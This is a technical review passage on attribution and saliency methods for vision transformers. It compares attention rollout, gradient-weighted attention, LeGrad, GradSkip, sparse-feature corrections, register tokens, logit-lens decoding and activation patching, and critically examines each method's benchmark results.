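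Raw attention still carries some information about which pixels matter. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* tested the last layer's attention weights on ViT-Base. Accuracy averaged 23.99% when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 45.55% when the least relevant were. The gap of 21.56 points is well above the zero expected of a random map.

Language researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based importance, and that quite different weights could often produce the same prediction. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) then trained models to put little attention on words they still relied on, and the resulting weights misled human evaluators. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision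 Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, cites both results as reasons not to read attention as attribution in vision transformers. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), arguing that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, hold that attention is not the same as explanation but can support meaningful interpretations.

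Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction are weak evidence against faithfulness, because a faithful map only has to describe the weights the model used. Models trained to produce deceptive attention weights are a bigger problem for attention maps, since they show that a model can depend on an input it barely attends to. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

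### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to combine the weights of all layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

$$\hat A_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

The class token's row of the product is the map. Take a class token and a single patch, with the same attention in two layers:

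$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A\hat A = \begin{pmatrix}0.66 & 0.34\\ 0.17 & 0.83\end{pmatrix}$$

The patch gets 0.34, the sum of the contributions from two paths. Information from the patch can move to the class token in the first layer and stay there in the second (0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16), or it can stay at the patch's position in the first layer and move to the class token in the second (0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18).

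Long products of this kind tend to give different tokens similar maps. Using the same matrix for twelve layers, for example, gives the two tokens rows of about (0.34, 0.66) and (0.33, 0.67). Real layers differ from one another, but repeated averaging still pushes the maps towards tokens that receive attention from everywhere.

Rollout also inherits most of the faults of raw attention. It ignores the value vectors, so in the earlier example it would still favour the patch with the short value vector. It also leaves out the MLPs. It gives the same map for every class and doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Averaging over heads gives the same weight to a head that decides the prediction as to one that the later layers ignore, and the fixed weight of 0.5 assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. *Interior interpretability with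 attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout calculation passes along, not for how the model's hidden vectors change.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer language model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The last layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model for judging the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and rollout's correlation was only slightly higher than raw attention's (0.13 compared with 0.09).

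They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from each input to the output. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task (0.70), but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Later studies of image models left it out because it was too slow.

On ViT-Base, rollout scored 20.05 and 53.10 in the two removal orders, a gap of 33.05 points. Raw attention's gap was 21.56 points, so combining layers helped on that model even though rollout ignores values, MLPs and classes.

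### Weighting attention by class gradients

Gradients can put back much of what rollout leaves out. In a single layer where the class score is a weighted sum of what the values add, $s = \sum_j A_j\,(v_j \cdot w)$, the gradient with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_j} = v_j \cdot w$$

The gradient of the class score with respect to an attention weight measures how much the patch's value vector adds to that class per unit of attention. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives the patch's contribution. In the cat and dog example, the products are 0.09 and 0 for "cat", and 0 and 2 for "dog". In a deep network the later layers are not linear, so the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, and the product is no longer exact.

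Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed two methods on this principle. Transformer Attribution, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiplies the gradient by a relevance score $R$ that a form of LRP assigns to each attention weight:

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell)^+\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The method then multiplies the layers' matrices as in rollout.

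At residual connections, two branches can nearly cancel and receive extreme shares of relevance, such as 1,000 and −999 for a total of 1. Transformer Attribution rescales the branches by their absolute totals, which gives each about 0.5. This keeps the numbers stable but hides that the branches had opposite effects.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP and used the attention weights themselves:

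$$\bar A_\ell = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_\ell \odot A_\ell)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_\ell R$$

The method that Mehri and colleagues call GenAtt starts with the matrix $R$ as the identity and needs access only to the attention modules. On ViT-Base, its gap between the two removal orders was 37.29 points, compared with 37.13 for Transformer Attribution, so the latter's use of LRP added almost nothing there.

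GenAtt also handles models in which one set of tokens attends to another, such as DETR, a detector that uses separate query tokens to find objects. Chefer and colleagues turned each method's maps for DETR into object outlines. Average precision was 13.1 for GenAtt, 7.2 for Transformer Attribution and 0.1 for rollout. These scores measure localisation, and Chefer and colleagues lowered the usual overlap requirement from 0.5 to 0.2 because the maps were not meant as outlines.

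Because GenAtt discards negative values, a patch that lowers the class score gets zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. The clipping happens before the averaging, so a patch that adds 2 through one of two heads and subtracts 2 through the other gets a score of 1, although its net effect is zero. GenAtt also gives zero to the blank patch from the earlier sections, which lowered the score by taking attention away from the object. The patch's value vector adds nothing, so the gradient for its attention weight is zero.

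#### Gradients or layers?

Two ablations seem to conflict on how much of the improvement comes from combining layers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* reports a gap of 37.13 points for the full method and 34.42 when it uses only the layer nearest the output, so combining layers added less than 3 points. In *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a version without aggregation had a gap of 12.97 points, and combining layers raised it to 38.27.

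The starting points probably explain the difference. Wu, Duan and colleagues applied their baseline to the input tokens. In the other study, the layer near the input also did badly on its own, with a gap of 10.09. So aggregation looks essential when starting from an early layer but minor when starting from the last one. Wu, Kang and colleagues, using their own faithfulness score, likewise found that both gradients and aggregation help.

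The gradient matters less than one might expect. When the first study replaced it with the plain attention weight and kept the LRP relevance, the gap fell only to 34.65. This doesn't show that attention alone would have been enough, because the relevance scores already contain information about the values.

### Adding information about the tokens

AttCAT, which Qiang, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the tokens instead. It computes Input×Gradient for each token in each layer and weights the result by the attention $\alpha$ that the token receives, averaged over heads:

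$$\text{AttCAT}_i = \sum_\ell \alpha_i^\ell \sum_k z_{i,k}^\ell\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{i,k}^\ell}$$

AttCAT keeps negative scores, so it can show evidence against a class. But it also inherits the errors of ordinary token gradients, which would explain why LibraGrad's correction improved it far more than it improved GenAtt.

TokenTM, the method of Wu, Duan and colleagues, measures what each layer does to a token. Let $z_j$ be the token before the layer and $\tilde z_j$ the vector that attention would add from it at full weight. TokenTM multiplies the attention weight by the change in length and by a factor for direction:

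$$T_{ij} = A_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde z_j\rVert}{\lVert z_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{e^{\cos(z_j,\tilde z_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z_k,\tilde z_k)}}$$

It then weights $T$ by the positive gradients, adds the identity and multiplies across layers. The MLPs get a similar update, with each token attending only to itself.

The length ratio corrects the ranking of the two patches in the opening example. If both tokens had length 10 before the layer, the patch with more attention gets 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 and the other gets 0.1 · 2 = 0.2. The direction factor is harder to justify because it gives a higher score to a token that points the same way after the transformation as before, while a layer might turn a token precisely to make it useful for the class.

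The direction factor sums to one over all tokens, so with 197 tokens it averages about 0.005. As a side effect, the contributions of the attention layers and MLPs are small next to the identity matrix. Multiplying such matrices gives almost the same result as adding up each layer's separate contribution, and the MLP update nearly vanishes.

Wu, Duan and colleagues compared the methods on DeiT. The table gives the gap, in points, between the two removal orders when each method explains the predicted class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

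| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.26 | 11.29 | 8.61 |
| Attention rollout | 10.89 | 21.99 | 16.38 |
| AttCAT | 0.63 | −0.88 | 1.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 38.48 | 24.01 | 19.66 |
| GenAtt | 41.65 | 33.90 | 34.62 |
| TokenTM | 42.37 | 37.76 | 38.71 |

Rollout beats raw attention on CIFAR but falls well behind it on ImageNet, so its advantage on ViT-Base does not hold for every model. GenAtt and TokenTM lead on all three datasets, with TokenTM ahead of GenAtt by about 4 points on CIFAR and less than 1 on ImageNet. In the ablation on ViT-Base, the length ratio added 0.48 points and the direction factor 0.49. Values and gradients therefore account for most of these methods' performance, and the extra token measurements add a small gain.

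AttCAT does no better than a random map here. Mehri and colleagues found that it scored well above random even before the repair, and the difference in models may not fully explain this conflict. Their repaired FullGrad+, which uses no attention weights, outscored the original version of every one of these hybrids.

### Gradients without the weights

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, use the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the map and leave out the weights themselves. For each layer, LeGrad averages all the tokens and passes the average to the classifier, which gives a class score $s^\ell$ for that layer. The map for patch $j$ is

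$$E_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell \frac{1}{H(N+1)}\sum_{h,i}\left(\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A^\ell_{h,i,j}}\right)^{\!+}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $N$ the number of patches. The sum over $i$ covers the attention that every token pays to patch $j$, not just the class token's.

LeGrad measures how much a layer's score would rise if the tokens attended more to a patch, which can differ from what the patch contributed. For example, a patch whose value adds 50 to the score per unit of attention contributes 0.05 if its attention weight is 0.001. A second patch whose value adds 20 per unit contributes 2 if its weight is 0.1. LeGrad scores these patches 50 and 20, so it ranks the first higher even though the second contributed more.

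The target scores are a second reason to doubt that LeGrad is faithful to the model. A ViT-B/16 does not classify from the average of its tokens, and it makes no predictions at intermediate layers. LeGrad explains predictions that a person could read out of the model, which may differ from the prediction it actually made.

The design does make LeGrad fast and flexible, though. Each gradient passes back through only one layer, and on ViT-B/16 LeGrad processed 96 images per second, compared with 21 for GenAtt and 108 for Grad-CAM. Bousselham and colleagues also ran it on a model with 2.5 billion parameters and on SigLIP, which combines the patch tokens through a final attention layer instead of using a class token. For SigLIP, LeGrad applies that final layer to every intermediate set of tokens and differentiates with respect to the layer's attention weights.

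Most of the evidence for LeGrad concerns localisation. The researchers used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and compared the maps with object outlines. LeGrad's intersection over union was 58.66%, against 47.47% for GenAtt and 43.83% for raw attention. Part of that lead depends on the cut-off used to turn each map into an outline. Keeping only values above 0.5 on each map's scale penalises a map with a few very high peaks, even if it ranks the patches well. Average precision needs no cut-off, and on that measure LeGrad scored 82.49%, GenAtt 78.29% and raw attention 76.05%.

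The same caution applies to the most striking result, which comes from OpenImages, a collection with thousands of object classes. LeGrad scored 48.38% and the next best method 9.44%, again with a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Raw attention scored 0.94%, which suggests that the cut-off removed almost everything from its maps.

LeGrad beat rollout, raw attention, Grad-CAM and GenAtt in the removal tests. It was about level with TextSpan when the most important regions were removed first, and slightly ahead when the least important were removed first. TextSpan is a method for CLIP models that compares intermediate features with a text description. LeGrad is better at finding objects than at telling classes apart. In the grid test of Wróbel and colleagues, it scored barely higher on DINO-B than a uniform map would.

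### Choosing heads, layers and features

Several methods from 2026 still combine attention and gradients but select more carefully what to include. *FocusViT* weights each head separately and skips layers that don't improve the explanation, as judged by faithfulness on validation images. It reports more faithful and sparser maps than existing methods. Flaws in the faithfulness measure can therefore affect the maps, because the method may exclude a layer that the model relies on if including it lowers the score.

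*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* also weights the heads. Its method, GradSkip, bases each head's weight equally on how large the gradients are at the tokens the head attends to and how concentrated its attention is. It measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is near 0 for even attention and near 1 when a few weights dominate. In an experiment, using only the most concentrated quarter of heads raised the insertion-minus-deletion score by 0.264 compared with using all heads, while using only the least concentrated quarter lowered it by 0.091.

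GradSkip replaces rollout's fixed split between attention and the residual connection with one that depends on the image. If $O^\ell$ is a layer's output and $O^{\ell-1}$ its input, the share that goes through attention is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum|\nabla O^\ell \odot O^\ell|}{\sum|\nabla O^\ell \odot O^\ell| + \sum|\nabla O^\ell \odot O^{\ell-1}|}$$

The paper argues that layers which change little will pass most relevance through the residual connection. The formula doesn't do this if $O^\ell$ is the full output of the layer. A layer that changes nothing has $O^\ell = O^{\ell-1}$, so $\beta$ is exactly 0.5, the same split as in rollout. The method also uses absolute values and vector lengths throughout, so it counts evidence against a class the same as evidence for it.

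Even so, GradSkip did well in the paper's tests on ImageNet. On ViT-Base, with removed pixels set to the mean colour, its insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.45. MUTEX, which derives masks from attention, scored 0.43, and Transformer Attribution scored 0.29. GradSkip needed 69 billion operations per map, compared with 1,003 billion for MUTEX and 378 billion for Transformer Attribution.

GradSkip's lead over MUTEX is small compared with the effect of tuning. GradSkip ignores heads whose gradient measure falls below a quarter of the layer's maximum. Its score drops to 0.37 without this threshold and to 0.38 with a threshold of one half. The researchers tuned the threshold on ImageNet's validation images, from which they also drew the test images. They tuned the competing methods too, but a method this sensitive to one setting may do worse on a model it hasn't been tuned for.

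#### Sparse features on chest X-rays

Šula corrects GenAtt with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each token $x_t$ as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. Let $f_t$ be the strengths of the features in patch $t$, $D$ the matrix that turns features back into a token, and $g_t$ the gradient of the class logit at that token. Each patch gets the score

$$s_t = \sum_k (D^\top g_t)_k\, f_{t,k}$$

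so a feature counts if it is both present and influential. The method compares each patch's score with the median patch, converts the difference into a factor, and multiplies GenAtt's attention to that patch by it. With a maximum factor of 10, the correction can raise a patch's weight tenfold or cut it to a tenth.

Šula tested this on 33,920 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, patients with other pneumonias and healthy people, split into training, validation and test sets. Šula also tested it on endoscopy images and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. SaCo, a score from Wu, Kang and colleagues, measures whether groups of patches with higher attributions have larger effects when each group is covered separately. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the summed attributions of random sets of 20 patches and the change in the logit when those patches are covered. Pixel flipping is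 a deletion test, so lower scores are better. As a control, Šula shuffled the columns of $D$, which breaks the link between each feature and its meaning.

| Data | Method | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | GenAtt | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With features | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | With shuffled features | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | GenAtt | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
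| | With features | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | With shuffled features | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | GenAtt | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | With features | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled features | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The real features improve all nine scores, and only the gain in pixel flipping on endoscopy images is not statistically significant. Šula concludes that the improvement requires meaningful features. The algebra casts doubt on that. Rearranging the sum gives

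$$s_t = g_t \cdot (D f_t) \approx g_t \cdot x_t$$

because the autoencoder's purpose is to make $D f_t$ reproduce the token. The right-hand side is ordinary Input×Gradient at that layer, with no features in it. On ImageNet the autoencoders reproduced about 99% of the variance in the tokens. What they miss, and any constant they add when rebuilding a token, could still matter, since LayerNorm can make the products in Input×Gradient nearly cancel. But the shuffled control can't settle the question. Shuffling $D$ destroys the features' meaning and the reconstruction at the same time, so it would also ruin a score that depended only on the reconstruction. A correction based on plain Input×Gradient would be the right comparison, and the thesis doesn't include one.

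The features help a person see why a score changed. In photographs of academic gowns, a feature that responds to faces lowered the scores of patches showing the wearer's face, and another lowered the scores of watermarks. In some of the images where the correction made the faithfulness scores worse, a fur feature had removed attribution from a giant panda's coat, and a feature for feathers and animal skin had removed it from vultures and bald eagles.

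## Whether a patch token still represents its patch

Šula's method scores tokens inside the model, as do AttCAT, FullGrad+ and Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. To draw a map, these methods put each token's score on the image patch it came from, which assumes that the token still represents that patch. This is true at the input, where the model computes each token from the pixels of one patch. It becomes less true with every layer, because attention adds information from other patches.

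Methods that trace attribution back to the pixels, such as Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP, do not need to assume that a patch token still represents its patch. Attention rollout and GenAtt also try to trace the mixing between tokens back to the input.

### How far the tokens mix

Suppose attention replaced a tenth of every token with an average over the whole image in each layer. After twelve layers, about $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$ of a token would still come directly from its own patch. Real layers add vectors of different lengths and directions, and attention weights some patches more heavily than others, so no single percentage describes how much of a patch its token retains.

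Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, measured the mixing indirectly in DINOv2-g, a 40-layer vision transformer trained without labels. For each image, they took one ordinary patch token at random from the model's output and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's ImageNet class from that token alone. The classifier was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a classifier given the class token. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels rarely shows enough to pick one class out of 1,000, so the token must contain a good deal of information about the rest of the image. It also retains some information about where it came from, because another linear model correctly predicted an ordinary token's exact position in the grid 41.7% of the time.

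### Background tokens that store the whole image

A few tokens have lost much more of the link to their patch. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of DINOv2-g's output tokens had roughly ten times the norm, or vector length, of the others. These high-norm tokens emerge around layer 15, mostly at patches that look almost the same as their neighbours, such as uniform background. Linear models trained on single tokens showed what they contain:

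| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the token's position | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Rebuilding the patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the tokens of redundant patches to store image-wide information. An attribution map can then give a high score to a patch of empty sky that the model doesn't depend on, although the model may depend on the token at that position.

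*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) showed that the model needs the information stored in high-norm tokens, but that it matters little which position holds it. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, these tokens appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at the affected positions. The researchers copied the highest activation of these neurons to a position of their choice and set the neurons to zero everywhere else, which moved the high-norm token to that position. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3% even when they moved it to an extra token that belonged to no patch, but fell by about 20% when they set the neurons to zero everywhere.

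Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the model such extra tokens, called registers, from the start of training. This removed the high-norm patch tokens in all three kinds of model they tested. It only partly solves the problem for attribution, because a map of the retrained or edited model doesn't describe the original one. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) also warns that if a model takes its global information from registers, its patch features may no longer match its image-wide features, which makes it harder to locate the evidence in the image.

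High-norm tokens also occur in fairly small models. Darcet and colleagues found them in DINOv2 only at the "Large" size and above, but in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at the "Base" size. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and also found them in the "Small" DeiT-III, though not in the "Base" DINOv2. In some images, they found that one patch dominated the "Large" DINOv2's attention map although its token had an ordinary norm. Checking norms therefore won't catch every misleading peak in an attention map.

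#### Registers do not put the information back

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that large norms are only a symptom. They measured the cosine similarity between each patch token and the class token, then checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the rectangle around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 68.4% for a ResNet. Because the ResNet is a convolutional network with no class token, they used the average of all positions instead. Adding registers to the ViT removed the large norms, but the share fell to 41.5%.

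They then masked patches in the input image of a ViT-B/16. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when they started with the least similar patches instead. So a map of these similarities would rank the patches almost in reverse order of how much the model's accuracy depends on their pixels.

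Shi and colleagues explain this as "lazy aggregation", in which the model spreads information about the object into the many background tokens and uses them as a shortcut. The masking test supports only part of this explanation. It shows that the model doesn't need the content of those patches, but not whether it uses their tokens, because a masked patch still has a token that can store information. A second experiment tested mixing more directly by restricting attention in every layer of a ViT-Small to small windows. The share of images with the most similar patch inside the rectangle rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Long-range mixing therefore seems to both misplace information and help the classifier.

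### Reading patch tokens with the class head

A quick way to make a map is to pass every patch token through the final LayerNorm and the classifier (or class head), as if it were the class token, and record the logit for the class of interest. The idea comes from the "logit lens" for language models, which normally apply their output layer to every token. Most vision transformers train the classifier only on the class token, so the logit it gives for a patch token is not guaranteed to mean the same thing.

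Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether patch tokens still represent their patches in dozens of models, using PartImageNet++, a set of images with object outlines. For each image, they averaged the decoded scores of the object's tokens and of the background tokens, then counted how often the object's average was higher. They usually decoded the layer before the last, because in most of these models the last layer's patch tokens don't affect the output and so get no direct training signal. For CLIP and similar models, the score was the similarity between the token and a caption naming the object.

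| Model | Object scores higher | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% | – |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | – |

On DeiT-S/16, the decoded map almost always favours the background, although the model classifies the images about as well as ViT-B/16. The same happens with ViT-B/16 after training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Every model trained to match images with captions was also inverted, with SigLIP's 22.5% the highest figure.

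Differences in norm don't explain the inverted classifiers. When Schaffer and colleagues compared only the directions of the vectors, DeiT-S/16 scored 1.3%. Registers don't determine whether a map is inverted either, since they lowered the score for DINOv2-L but raised it from 75.6% to 96.8% for DINOv2-g. In small transformers trained on artificial images, changing only the random seed could turn a map from aligned to inverted.

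The 98.4% for ViT-B/16 seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that the tokens most similar to the class token lie in the background. Some of the difference may arise because similarity to the whole class token also reflects features that the classifier ignores for the class in question. The two teams also used separately trained models, and the sharpness-aware version shows how much training can matter. Even a high figure is evidence only of localisation.

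#### One classifier with opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a perfect classifier can have an inverted map. Their toy images are rows of $N$ numbers, one of which is the object while the others are random background. The object's class determines the distribution from which its number comes. For class $i$, let $e_n$ measure how much better the number at position $n$ fits that class than it fits the background. The classifier doesn't know where the object is, so the best it can do is add up the evidence from all positions:

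$$\text{logit}_i = \log v + \beta_i, \qquad v = \sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n$$

The constant $\beta_i$ accounts for how common the class is and how widely its numbers vary.

A transformer with a single attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token starts with its own evidence $e_n$, and the class token starts with zero. Attention is even across all tokens and adds $\alpha v$ to each of them, where $\alpha$ is a number set by the weights. The classifier divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token $\alpha$ cancels, so the prediction is the same for every permitted value. A patch token also contains its own evidence through the residual connection, and its decoded score is

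$$\log\!\left(\frac{e_n}{\alpha} + v\right) + \beta_i$$

Take an object with evidence 10 and two background patches with evidence 1 each, so that $v = 12$. The values inside the logarithm are:

| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object token | Background token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 13 |
| −1 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| 100 | 12 | 12.1 | 12.01 |

The map highlights the object when $\alpha = 1$, highlights the background when $\alpha = -1$, and is almost flat when $\alpha = 100$. Attention can carry the evidence with its sign flipped because the classifier flips it back. The residual connection carries a copy whose sign was never flipped, so the classifier gives that copy the wrong sign. Schaffer and colleagues prove that, if the class differs from the background, the object scores higher on average for every positive $\alpha$ and lower for every $\alpha \leq -1$. Training can't favour one version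 because they all make the same predictions and so have the same loss.

The toy model has only one layer, and the proof doesn't predict which kind of map a real network will produce. The proof also concerns patch tokens that no later layer uses. In the real classifiers and caption-matching models whose last-layer patch tokens are also unused, decoding the last layer gave the same kind of map as decoding the layer before it. For example, CLIP-B/16 went from 2.0% to 14.3%, which is still strongly inverted.

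The proof shows that reading a patch token with the class head isn't justified without first checking the model. It doesn't affect methods that trace influence back to the input. All versions of the toy model compute the same function of the image, so image gradients, Integrated Gradients and tests that cover parts of the image each give the same map for every version. Relevance propagation does too, because the class token receives contributions of $10\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and the basic rule therefore assigns the object ten twelfths of the relevance whatever $\alpha$ is. Gradient methods can still fail for other reasons, and Schaffer and colleagues leave experiments with them to future work.

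AttCAT and FullGrad+ are intermediate cases. They use the gradient of the real output, which accounts for its sign, but they still leave each token's score at the token's original position. LeGrad is more likely to go wrong if tokens no longer represent their patches, because it applies the classifier to averages of intermediate tokens.

### Testing tokens by activation patching

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. The later layers then process the copied vectors as they normally would, so nobody has to assume that the class head can read a patch token. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn this into an attribution method called CAAP. For a ViT-B/16 it works as follows:

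1. Run the model on the photograph and on a blank white image, and store the tokens from every layer of both runs.
2. Choose a patch. In the blank run, replace its token and those of its eight neighbours with the stored tokens from the photograph, in each of the first eight layers.
3. Recompute the class token layer by layer. For a patch away from the edge, it now attends to nine tokens from the photograph and 187 from the blank image.
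4. After layer 8, let the nine inserted tokens develop through the remaining four layers, while the blank tokens keep their stored values.
5. Read the score of the target class, which becomes the attribution of the chosen patch, and repeat for every other patch.

Izadi and colleagues give each patch its own copy of the class token and block attention between the copies, so the method computes all the scores in one additional pass instead of 196 separate runs.

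The sign problem in the toy model does not affect CAAP. If every blank token has evidence 1, inserting the object's token before the attention layer gives $10 + 1 + 1 = 12$ and inserting a background token gives 3, for every permitted $\alpha$. CAAP also works on CLIP-B/16, whose decoded maps are inverted. The highest point of CAAP's map for that model fell on the object in 71.88% of ImageNet images.

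#### How deep to patch

The cutoff of two thirds of the layers is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues patched from the first layer up to every possible cutoff and found that the insertion and deletion scores were best at intermediate depths. Tokens from the earliest layers contain little information about the class, while those from the last layers contain too much from elsewhere in the image. This explanation fits the attention patterns in CLIP-L, where the difference between how much an object's patches attend to each other and how much they attend to the background is largest in the middle layers and shrinks afterwards.

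The insertion score changed little over a broad range of cutoffs. However, the researchers used the same 500 ImageNet images for these experiments and for the comparison with other methods, which may give CAAP a small advantage. The colour of the blank image barely affected the faithfulness scores, but inserting a single token without its neighbours made them clearly worse.

#### Insertion and deletion results

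The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet; higher is better. ViT-CX builds its explanations from patch embeddings and their effect on the output. "Corrected gradients" means Input×Gradient combined across layers with LibraGrad's correction.

| Method | ViT-L | CLIP-L | DINOv2-L | DeiT3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −11.58 | 4.82 | 10.86 | −5.54 |
| Transformer Attribution | 14.77 | 22.15 | 10.59 | 29.12 |
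| Grad-CAM | 21.40 | 26.46 | 26.65 | 30.37 |
| ViT-CX | 22.79 | 19.38 | 28.51 | 20.43 |
| Corrected gradients | 19.22 | 30.97 | 14.18 | 35.77 |
| CAAP | 30.75 | 41.52 | 36.98 | 33.28 |

CAAP leads by about 8 to 11 points on three of the models but loses to corrected gradients on DeiT3-L. There it has the better deletion score but a lower insertion score, 64.84 against 69.49. The lower insertion score is surprising because CAAP looks for patches that support the class on their own, a procedure that resembles the insertion test and may give CAAP an advantage in general. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, CAAP comes third with 20.33, behind RISE at 23.13 and corrected gradients at 20.74.

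A simpler method pastes the pixels of the same 3 by 3 region into a blank image and reads the class score, so comparing it with CAAP shows what the internal tokens add. The pixel version's insertion score minus its deletion score is 13.88 on ViT-L, 31.47 on CLIP-L, 29.62 on DINOv2-L and 31.17 on DeiT3-L. CAAP does better on all four models, but by only about 2 points on DeiT3-L. The paper reports smaller differences for the pixel version, such as 14.93 on CLIP-L, which do not match its own insertion and deletion scores and overstate CAAP's advantage.

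#### What a patched score measures

The 3 by 3 neighbourhood limits the detail of the map. On a ViT-B/16 it covers 48 by 48 pixels, and the neighbourhoods of two adjacent patches share six of their nine tokens. If the model relied on a small watermark inside one patch, all nine positions whose neighbourhoods include that patch could score highly. The map would then show a blurred square, and a reader could not tell which patch contained the watermark.

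The patched run also puts the model in a state that no photograph would produce, because the blank tokens keep the values they had in an entirely blank image and are never updated in response to the tokens next to them. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the combined activations do not follow the model's usual distribution, but report no harm in practice. The colour of the blank image hardly matters, which is reassuring, though all of their blank images lead to the same kind of artificial state. The intervention establishes that the inserted tokens cause the change in the score in the artificial run, but the same tokens may have a different effect in the original image.

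Mixing is the more serious difficulty, because the tokens that CAAP inserts have already been through up to eight layers of attention. If those layers copied a bird's features into a patch of sky, inserting the sky's token could produce a high score for "bird", even though changing the sky's pixels would make no difference. The score measures how much evidence for the class is stored at a position, and that evidence may have come from another part of the image. Stopping at two thirds of the depth reduces mixing but cannot prevent it, because it begins in the first layer.

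High-norm tokens are the obvious risk, since they appear at layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, well within the range that CAAP would patch. They might explain CAAP's weak localisation on DINOv2-L, where its highest point fell on the object in 41.41% of images, compared with 52.34% for pasted pixels. CAAP scored 57.03% on DINOv2-B, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm tokens. But the explanation is uncertain, because CAAP also did well on CLIP-B/16, a close relative of the OpenCLIP model that has them. Leakage doesn't seem to dominate overall. CAAP had the lowest deletion score of the compared methods on all four large models, and the deletion test removes pixels, so the patches CAAP ranks highest usually do contain something the model needs.

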